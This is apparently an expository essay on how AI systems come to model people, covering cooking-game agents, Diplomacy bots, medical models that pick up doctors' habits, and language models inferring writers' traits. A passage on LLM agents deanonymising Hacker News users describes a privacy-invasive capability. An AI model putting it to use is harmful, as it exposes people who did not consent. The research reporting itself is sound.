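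Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in a cramped kitchen put onions into pots, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both cooks receive the same reward, and they easily get in each other's way. They recorded people playing together and trained a network to imitate them. One set of agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents in training, and another learned by playing with the network that imitated people.

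The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. But when Carroll and colleagues paired them with a human model held back for testing, the self-play agents did significantly worse than the agents that had trained with a human model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning algorithm, which benefited from a human model only if the model exactly matched its partner. A planner that relies completely on a human model may therefore gain little from an inaccurate one.

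Much of the gain came from agents adjusting to what the person was doing. A self-play agent trains with a copy of itself, so it acts as if its partner will do the other half of the routine the two copies developed. When a person does something else, the agent may keep waiting for an onion the person doesn't bring.

### Partners made without human data

The 2019 result showed that ordinary self-play prepared agents poorly for working with people, but it left open whether a remedy required human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues found a remedy that did not. They trained a group of self-play agents from different random starting points so that the agents developed different conventions. They also kept copies from the early and middle stages of training to serve as less skilled partners. A new agent then learned to cook with all of them.

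Agents trained with this method, fictitious co-play, scored significantly higher with real people than agents trained through self-play. They also outscored an agent trained with an imitation of human play, the approach Carroll and colleagues had favoured. People preferred working with them too. Training with a varied set of artificial cooks apparently prepared agents for human partners better than training with a narrow imitation learned from limited recordings.

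Kunal Jha and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchens instead of the partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, a single agent trained by playing with itself across a huge number of generated layouts, and then worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. A routine that depends on one counter fails in the next kitchen, so the training favours habits that work in many kitchens, such as keeping out of the other cook's way.

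Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained self-play agents across generated kitchens. Six of these agents, together with their early, middle and late versions, then became partners for a new agent, which practised with them in changing kitchens. Each of 73 people then played with six different agents in random order. The new agent earned the highest average score in both kitchens used, although it had never trained in either and four of its competitors had trained specifically on each. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

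Varied surroundings may not be enough, as a simpler task showed. Two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. With an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar goal positions, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts got only about half the reward of one that had also practised with varied partners, because it had still learned conventions that its new partner didn't share. Similarly, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reported that agents trained with a range of suboptimal partners had fewer collisions per delivery when they cooked with real people.

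These results show that good teamwork with people doesn't always need human data. They do not show that human data would add nothing, since none of the six agents in Zhang and colleagues' test was trained on recordings of people. Overcooked also makes it easier to do without human data, because the kitchen limits what any sensible cook will do. A person and a program trying to deliver soup will fetch onions for much the same reasons.

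### A human model from artificial partners

While their agent learned to cook, Zhang and colleagues also trained it to predict the next state of the kitchen from its own move and a running summary of the game. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent could reduce its prediction error by learning about partners. The extra task in effect added predictive pressure to the existing planning pressure. Agents trained without it coordinated less well with unfamiliar agents.

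The agent predicted its human partners' movements much better than chance, although it had never trained with a person. Its summary of the game also contained an estimate of its partner's skill. A simple classifier could use the summary to tell whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier's accuracy improved as the game went on. In games with people, the same classifier's outputs loosely matched how much experience of Overcooked they reported.

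The agent's choices varied with this estimate. In one situation, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled and could be expected to fill the other. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

Unlike the self-play driving policy, which had no memory and could only respond to road users in general, this agent formed a behavioural model that distinguished one person from another, even though it had met no humans in training. Zhang and colleagues found that the model captures a partner's broad skill but not their detailed intentions. The classifier found no comparable estimate of skill in the agent trained across many kitchens but only with itself, yet that agent still worked with people reasonably well.

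### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy mixes rivalry with cooperation among seven players, who represent European powers before the First World War. They move simultaneously, and nobody can advance far without help that others are free to withhold. The minimax guarantee that holds for two players is no longer useful with seven, because the other six can gang up on anyone, and an equilibrium strategy protects a player only if the rest follow the same equilibrium.

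In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot send messages. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player version the same approach produced a strategy that was incompatible with the play of agents first trained on human games. They took this as strong evidence that the seven-player game has several equilibria, and concluded that self-play alone might not be enough to master it.

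Their next approach kept self-play but tied it to human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) starts with a network that imitates human players. The agent then looks for moves that score well, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. In its simplest form, the rule is

probability of move a ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a) / λ)

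where τ(a) is how often people would choose the move, u(a) is its estimated score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that the rarer move scores 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent plays the rarer move about 23% of the time. With λ at 0.02, it does so about 94% of the time. A large λ keeps the agent close to human custom, and a small one lets it pursue the score.

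The agent applies this rule to the other players as well as to itself, so it expects them to behave like competent people. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they finished first and third in the ratings.

Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages between players. A language model trained on conversations from human games wrote its messages, and a planning component used its conversations with the other players to predict what each would do and to choose its moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

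Some human data was unavoidable for the messages, because programs that play only with each other can invent signals but have no reason to invent English. Human data was less clearly necessary for the moves. DORA, which learned through one form of self-play, failed to fit in with human-like players, and the later successes in Overcooked suggest that more varied training partners might have helped. However, a Diplomacy player depends on much subtler customs than an Overcooked player does, including when to keep a promise.

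### Predicting people and adapting to them

A player that does well with people may not be predicting them, and one that predicts them may not do well. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this distinction with two measures. "Literal theory of mind" is the ability to predict what another agent will do. "Functional theory of mind" is the ability to respond well to it, which they measure by regret:

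regret = reward of the best possible response to this partner − reward actually obtained

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. The largest LLAMA-2 model, from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. But it made almost no use of these predictions and kept choosing all three options about equally, so its regret was 0.97 per round, close to the 1.0 that equilibrium play would give. Mixtral, another model of that generation, predicted equally well but had a regret of 0.54. The results show that a language model can predict an opponent's moves without using those predictions to choose its own. These models are long out of date, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

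A very simple learning program had a regret of only 0.08. It kept a table of how well each option had done after each combination of moves, and favored the options that had done best. Such a table can lead a player to choose paper even though no entry records that the opponent plays rock. Riemer and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent can respond optimally to others without an explicit model of them.

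Whether good play implies a human model therefore depends on what makes the play good. AlphaZero's play does not imply one, since its strategy would be just as sound if humans had never played chess. But a player that adapts to a person must carry some information about that person. If the opponent is human, even the table of payoffs, which may contain no explicit prediction, is a human model in the broad sense, because it records an effect of the person's habits and improves the program's choices.

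Riemer and colleagues also suggest measuring how much a task rewards adaptation by finding the best response to one partner, using it with another, and calculating the regret. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents who each repeat a single option, chosen at random, the regret averages one point per round. It would be zero in a game where one strategy was best with everybody. A task could score low on this measure and still reward information about people in general, as the corridor would if everyone kept to the same wall.

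Even where predicting people helps, a system need not model their psychology. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts behaviour with short computer programs, such as one that waits for a green light and then goes. A language model writes many candidate programs to explain what someone has done so far, and the method gives more weight to those that fit. If each program assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action it predicts and 0.05 to each of four alternatives, a single wrong prediction cuts a program's weight by a factor of 16 relative to one that predicted correctly.

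Jha and colleagues recorded people moving around a grid of coloured blocks and found that the method predicted their actions about as accurately as other people could. It also beat a system that inferred the person's beliefs and goals. But the language model had learned from human text, so the scripts contained some human knowledge. The people in this test were also acting alone. It would be much harder to capture in a script a Diplomacy player who is deciding whether to betray an ally while the ally decides whether to betray him.

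## Medical predictions that learn the habits of doctors

Most questions that doctors ask have a physical answer, such as whether a bone is broken or whether a patient will survive, and a broken hip doesn't react to a system the way drivers and opponents do. Information about human decisions can still improve medical predictions. Unlike weather stations, which take readings on a schedule, hospitals mostly collect data because somebody decided to examine a particular patient. The data therefore reflect that decision, which sometimes predicts the patient's future better than the measurement itself.

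### A blood test at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over a year in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and facts about the order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. The facts about the order were whether anyone had ordered the test, the hour and day of the week it was ordered, and how long it had been since the previous test of the same kind.

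For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test usually did worse. They did better for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups. Of 174 tests for which the timing, the result or both improved the prediction, timing did better than the result in 118.

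White blood cell counts, which can reveal an infection or leukaemia, follow a pattern that can look odd. Patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. The three-year survival rate was 85.4% for the first group, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% for those with an abnormally low one.

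Suppose a patient on a ward looks grey and confused in the middle of the night, and a worried doctor orders a blood test at once instead of waiting until morning. The record includes the time of the order but not how the patient looked. Across thousands of patients, those tested at that hour die more often, and a program trained to predict survival will learn the connection.

A normal result from a test ordered at night can indicate a higher risk of serious illness than an abnormal result from a routine test. Suppose, hypothetically, that one patient in ten is seriously ill, and that doctors order a night test for 60% of the seriously ill and 5% of the others. A night order then raises the probability of serious illness from 10% to 57%. Suppose also that the result is normal for half of the seriously ill and 90% of the others. A patient with a normal result at night still has a 43% probability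 of being seriously ill. If the hospital routinely tested everyone, a patient with an abnormal result would have only a 36% probability of being seriously ill.

The order adds information because the doctor saw something that isn't in the rest of the record. The order corresponds to Y in the formula for the office lamp, and the rest of the record corresponds to C. If C contained everything the doctor had noticed, the order would add nothing about how ill the patient was.

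Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, each with one kind of test and no diagnoses or drugs. Timing would probably add less to a model that used a fuller record. Some of timing's predictive value may also be biological, since certain blood levels vary over the day. And an early test often shows only that the patient is in hospital, because staff routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Separating inpatients from other patients explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival.

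The amount of data in a patient's record is similarly informative. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

All this amounts to a statistical human model. It captures when doctors tend to order which tests, and for what sort of patient.

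### Asthma as a good sign

Doctors also change what happens to their patients. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of the rule could have killed them. The project gave up its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could tell what other patterns like this they had learned.

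Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on the same patients, one that adds up separate effects that a person can read. It learned the asthma rule again, but this time an expert could delete or redraw the rule. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that such rules raise a model's accuracy on test data. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, but not for deciding on treatment.

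If a system had perfect results from examining a patient, it would not need to know that a doctor ordered a blood test at night, because the order only reveals what the doctor knows. It would still need to know whether the patient will get an intensive care bed, because the bed affects whether the patient lives. So when predicting survival under normal care, even a system with complete knowledge of the lungs has to take into account what doctors will do.

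### What a network found in hip X-rays

Images contain traces of clinicians too. A tube in a chest X-ray may show that a doctor has already diagnosed a collapsed lung. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) also mentions the ink marks clinicians draw around suspicious moles and the rulers they lay beside them. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of signs of the disease.

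Most traces are harder to see. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group to test whether a network could recover 19 facts from the image besides the presence of a fracture. Five were about the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 were about the hospital, such as the scanner, the department, the technician, the radiologist, the waiting time and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

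The network recovered all of them better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders with 0.79, slightly above its 0.78 for fractures.

To test whether the network was detecting fractures at all, the researchers paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with a similar one that didn't. The more characteristics they matched, the less the network could rely on anything except the fracture.

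| Test images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

By the last row, the network did no better than chance. A separate model, given only the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken, scored 0.89 on ordinary patients. Adding the X-ray did not improve its score.

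This was a weak system, though. The researchers used a network trained on everyday photographs to extract features from each X-ray, then reduced those features to ten numbers. The largest differences between the images came from the scanners, and only 572 of the training images had a fracture label. With so little to learn from, the system could pick up the hospital's traces much more easily than a thin crack in a bone.

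Badgeley and colleagues then ran the matching test on a better network, which William Gale and colleagues had built with X-rays from Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The test was less strict than in New York because there were fewer variables to match on, but it is still good evidence that the Adelaide network read the fracture directly. Gale's team had about twice as many training images as in New York, with fractures in 12% of them instead of 3%, and had partly checked the labels by hand. Their first network found the hip joint and cropped the picture around it, and a second examined the joint at much higher resolution. More and better data and a better design seem to have removed the need for the human proxy, though we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most.

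### Sepsis alarms before and after the doctor acts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder case because no single image shows it. In 2018 the records company Epic released a model that warns hospital staff of patients at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. In a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

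The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so an alarm based on it comes too late to help. Because the order was in the record, the model could match the doctor's suspicion without representing what the doctor thought. These results give no evidence that it modeled doctors' psychology.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture (a test for microbes) or a lactate blood test, which doctors often use when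 they suspect sepsis. The first version did worse at every site. So the new model seems to detect a good deal before doctors visibly act.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a more mixed result in a Massachusetts hospital system where staff could not see the scores. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores generated after the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order. A measure of precision improved at the same time, so the drop may be partly due to a change in which patients were compared.

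The reported figures also depend on how scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when every score was counted separately.

The second version's inputs still include nurses' assessments, procedures and the drugs that patients have received. The usual research definition of sepsis, which both validation studies used, also requires culture and antibiotic orders as evidence that a clinician suspected an infection. If nobody suspects or treats sepsis, the patient does not count as a case. A perfect predictor of this label would therefore have to predict partly what doctors will do.

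### Models pretrained on scans and records

Developers build many newer medical systems by training a foundation model on a large collection of images or records, then adapting it to particular tasks. A larger collection does not by itself remove the traces. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes the failure of brain-scan models on unfamiliar datasets to the models encoding images differently from one dataset to another.

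*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the output of a network that has not yet been pretrained can be used to tell where a brain scan was made. Differences between scanners survive almost any processing, so finding them in a trained model doesn't show that the model learned to use them. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the same point about hospitals and patients' demographics. To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the disease the same, or break the link between them, as the matching test did for hip fractures. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes another way to measure which encoded information a model uses.

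A scanner's signature is also information about a machine, and it carries information about people when staff send different patients to different machines, as they probably did in New York. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on their symptoms, the fracture rates in images from the two most used scanners no longer differed.

One correction method trains a simple classifier to identify the site from a model's output, deletes the directions in the data that the classifier used, and repeats. Other methods retrain the whole model to give the same answer whatever equipment produced the image. The review concludes that adaptation can reduce a model's dependence on such differences, but it found no evidence that removing all of them is always beneficial. A hospital that treats the worst cases differs from others in its patients as well as its equipment, so deleting everything that identifies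 it may delete signs of disease.

There are so far better arguments than measurements to show that models pretrained on health records learn doctors' habits. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that a test may be missing because a clinician thought it unnecessary, and that pretraining on raw records risks building such judgements into the model. A smaller study of bloodstream infections, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), found that gaps in the record were informative. It also gives an example of how they could become less so: if managers start judging nurses by whether they tick a box for each routine check, a ticked box will no longer be a good guide to the patient's condition. The French electricity model failed for the same reason in 2020, when Tuesdays were no longer busy.

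### Why more records may not separate the patient from the doctor

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system cannot, in general, work out which patterns in medical records come from the body and which from the staff, however many records it has and however many hospitals they come from.

One obstacle is that nobody knows what an untested patient's result would have been. If doctors choose whom to test partly because of what they expect to find, the tested patients are a poor guide to the rest. In a small example, Shahin and colleagues construct two populations that would produce identical records. The true blood value and the doctor's order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one population and 0.556 bits in the other.

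Comparing hospitals does not solve the problem either. Suppose that 30% of patients at one hospital have sepsis and 70% at another. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of the others. A model flags patients as high-risk, but it is wrong for 10% of those with sepsis and 10% of those without. At the first hospital, 79% of flagged patients have sepsis and 68% of flagged patients die. At the second, 95% have sepsis and 77% die. The same records would result if the flag were always right and the second hospital gave worse care. Data from more patients would give a more precise estimate of the gap of nearly ten percentage points, but would not show which explanation was true.

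Collecting data differently helps. If a hospital tests every patient, the decision to test no longer carries information. Shahin and colleagues show that one can then separate biology from care under further conditions, for instance if the test captures everything about the patient's body that affects the outcome, or if there are two tests with independent errors and the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients. Randomly varying which patients get tested would also add information that ordinary records lack.

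This limits what the predictions can explain. A system that only has to predict deaths at the hospitals where it was trained doesn't need to distinguish the effects of a patient's condition from those of the doctor's decisions, and its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

### When a better system drops the proxy

A more capable model should rely less on doctors' judgment when the disease is visible in the data and the labels are accurate. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show a fracture, a network reads them correctly 90% of the time, and the priority mark on the order is independently right 80% of the time. When the network sees a fracture, the probability that there is one is 90%. It rises to 97% if the order was marked urgent and falls to 69% if it wasn't. For a network that is right 99% of the time, the same mark raises the probability from 99% to 99.7% or lowers it to 96%. The more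 accurate network gains less from knowing what the doctor thought, just as the repair robot gains less from the engineer's timetable once it is good at repairs.

A system that has only the records cannot see the grey face, however capable it is, but it can improve by learning more about the person who did. If one doctor orders night tests for half of her patients and another for one patient in fifty, an order from the second means much more. Agniel and colleagues note that a fuller model of the care process would separate the data by clinic and clinician, and might include shift times. With enough data, a statistical model of doctors in general could become a behavioural model of particular ones. None of these studies shows a system that has done this, but some designers already use staff behaviour deliberately. Shahin and colleagues mention CONCERN, a warning system that predicts a patient's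 decline from patterns in nurses' record-keeping.

Training labels can also reflect doctors' judgments. Badgeley and colleagues took their labels from the notes of radiologists, who had often seen other images of the same patient. Some X-rays were therefore labeled as fractures although no fracture was visible in them. A stronger network trained on those labels would be rewarded for predicting what the radiologist wrote rather than the condition of the bone. A diagnosis in a hospital record is somebody's decision, whereas a protein's shape does not depend on people's choices about which proteins to measure.

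Once hospitals use a model, its warnings can affect that decision. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help turn the patient into a recorded case of sepsis. A system retrained on such records would partly learn how doctors respond to alarms. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility for the second Epic model. They found that sepsis rates stayed the same after its introduction, although the older model was already setting off alarms at all four health systems.

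## Predicting text written by people

People write nearly all the text that developers use to train language models, so the pressure to model people in order to predict well should be strongest here. A hospital record reflects both the patient's physical condition and the staff's decisions, whereas a person chose every word of an email or a film review.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it to minimize log loss, so one can measure in bits how much its predictions improve when it has information about the writer.

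### What the author's identity is worth

Suppose two authors are equally likely to have written a text, and one always writes "colour" while the other always writes "color". A predictor that can't tell them apart has one bit of uncertainty when it reaches that word. If it has identified the author from the earlier text, it has no uncertainty, which saves one bit. If the earlier text only makes one author 90% likely, the saving is about 0.53 bits, as in the office lamp example.

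If a predictor already makes perfect use of the text so far, learning who the author is reduces its uncertainty about the next word, on average, by the mutual information between the next word and the author, given that text. Over a whole document, these reductions can't add up to more than the initial uncertainty about the author, which is one bit for two equally likely authors and about 20 bits for a million.

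A model can predict text much better by working out facts about the author from the text itself. Suppose that a long article contains 50 different words with British and American spellings. A predictor that treats each spelling as a separate coin toss loses 50 bits. If it instead infers from the first of these words which spellings the author uses, it loses only one bit, a saving of 49. Being told the author's name in advance would save only one more. Training can therefore strongly reward a model for inferring things about writers, even if the data contain no names.

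Real writers are less consistent, and early language models only partly learned even this pattern. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, found that the training text mostly kept to one spelling convention within a document. Google's T5 model did too, but it did not extend the pattern to invented words with British or American spellings, so it had apparently learned which familiar words go together rather than a general rule. OpenAI's GPT-2, which like T5 is many generations old, had similar limits.

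*Human Language Modeling* (2022) measured a broader saving by giving a model access to other text by the same author. The model's perplexity was more than 46% lower than that of a GPT-2 model trained on the same data. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so a 46% reduction saves an average of about 0.9 bits per token, almost as much as the whole saving in the "colour" example. Some of this probably comes from subject matter. Someone who wrote about fishing last week may well write about it again, and a model can use that with very little information about the person.

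### From words to beliefs and goals

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text leads a model to infer the writer's beliefs and goals. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs to predict what else someone with this belief would think, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

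Andreas describes writing as a causal chain in which a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces words. A language model receives only the words. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the earlier steps, and that these representations influence what the models write.

To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles, without any information about their authors.

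A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. That is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An O-type author then draws the first five statements from a single set by chance in one article out of 16. No reader could detect this, so the best possible accuracy is 97.9%. Andreas also started the network from its average internal state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

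The same thing can happen with real text. Andreas describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit indicated whether the reviewer was favourable, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was good or bad. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match.

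Another of Andreas's examples concerns goals. Researchers asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. After an ordinary introduction, the models gave true answers about 38% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the introductions contained the facts needed to answer the questions, so the models' answers depended on what sort of person seemed to be writing.

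Andreas emphasises that these experiments reveal narrow aspects of belief and desire that are useful for specific tasks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a similar idea for current AI assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

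### What ordinary posts give away

If models can infer a good deal about writers, their answers to direct questions should show it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 520 public Reddit profiles. The researchers read each person's comments and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answer on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time.

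In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. Such clues often survive anonymisation. After a commercial tool had removed places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still identified location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

The 85.5% figure measures agreement with human judgement on attributes that the researchers felt reasonably sure about, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could work out the income of most Reddit users. But the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, and GPT-4 could do neither.

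More recent systems can often identify people by name from their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed direct identifiers, such as names and links, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. In a separate test that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, language models found 45.1% of the matches at a setting where 1% of their answers were wrong. An older method, adapted for the task and using no language models, found 0.1%.

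Lermen and colleagues note that these people were easier to identify than most because they had not tried to hide. The agent's success also depended partly on web searches. Still, the gap between the two methods shows how much information about a writer language models can extract from ordinary prose. These tests do not show whether a model also infers such things without being asked. Finding that out requires examining the model's internal workings.

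### Reading the user from a chatbot's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes text. Researchers often study them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes to look for information about a chatbot's user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They studied four attributes: age, gender, education and social class. Two language models generated the conversations by playing users with assigned attributes.

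The most accurate probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but they read the activations after the researchers had added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. A second set read the activations at the end of the user's own message and scored between 0.91 and 0.96, so the information was apparently present without the added sentence.

Chen and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the answers would change. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards a different kind of user each time, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its intended user. Guessing would be right half the time. When they used the second set of probes to choose the direction of the push, GPT-4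 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one conversation about a trip to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Predictive pressure may not fully explain this user model. Meta also trained Llama-2-Chat on people's ratings of its answers, and an answer that suits the user is likely to get a better rating. This training can therefore reward learning about users, in a way that resembles planning pressure. Andreas's encyclopedia network and the review network had no such training, so they are clearer evidence of the effect of prediction alone.

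An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using one network that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In five conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would later use, well before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions also suggested that Claude had classed the user as a non-native speaker of English.

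The method often invents details, so no single description is reliable. But the researchers found a likely cause in the training data, where some examples paired a message translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Every word of the reply depended on the writer's first language, so a model that guessed that language from faint cues in the English would have predicted the reply much better.

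Current models also respond to who the user is, even when that is irrelevant to the task. In 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the identities of 280 users, from ordinary Americans to prominent AI researchers, and compared its behaviour on the same questions. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would really act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with the prominent AI figures than with ordinary users. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points lower. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of trials. The researchers don't know why the effect arises. They supplied the identities, so the study doesn't test whether a model can infer them.

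### Surface patterns

A sceptic could reply that a probe finds only obvious clues in the text. If users who mention homework are mostly young, a probe could predict age by detecting "homework" in the activations, even if the model never combined such clues into an estimate of age.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this objection on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had used. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the chatbot's activations, scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Every score from the first set of probes fell within the classifier's margin of error. The task was easy because the role-playing models had been instructed to reflect the assigned attribute in the conversations. Garg concludes that the scores cannot show whether the chatbot represents its user.

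The same comparison supports the probes in other cases. For a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, a classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored later flips described the board with an accuracy of 0.81. A probe on the network's activations reached 0.99, so the network must have computed the effect of the flips. The probes for user attributes do not outperform word counts by a similar margin.

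*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in probes trained on messages that began with an explicit clue about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where they had to predict what the model itself would answer about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on the same task.

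To get closer to what a model uses, Holmov and colleagues worked with three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They collected about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. After each one, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about the user, on topics such as gender, income, emotional state and intent. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and fed these into a second copy of the model. The second copy received the question but not the conversation, so all its information about that user had to come from the 128 numbers. They trained the compression to make the second copy's answers match the first's.

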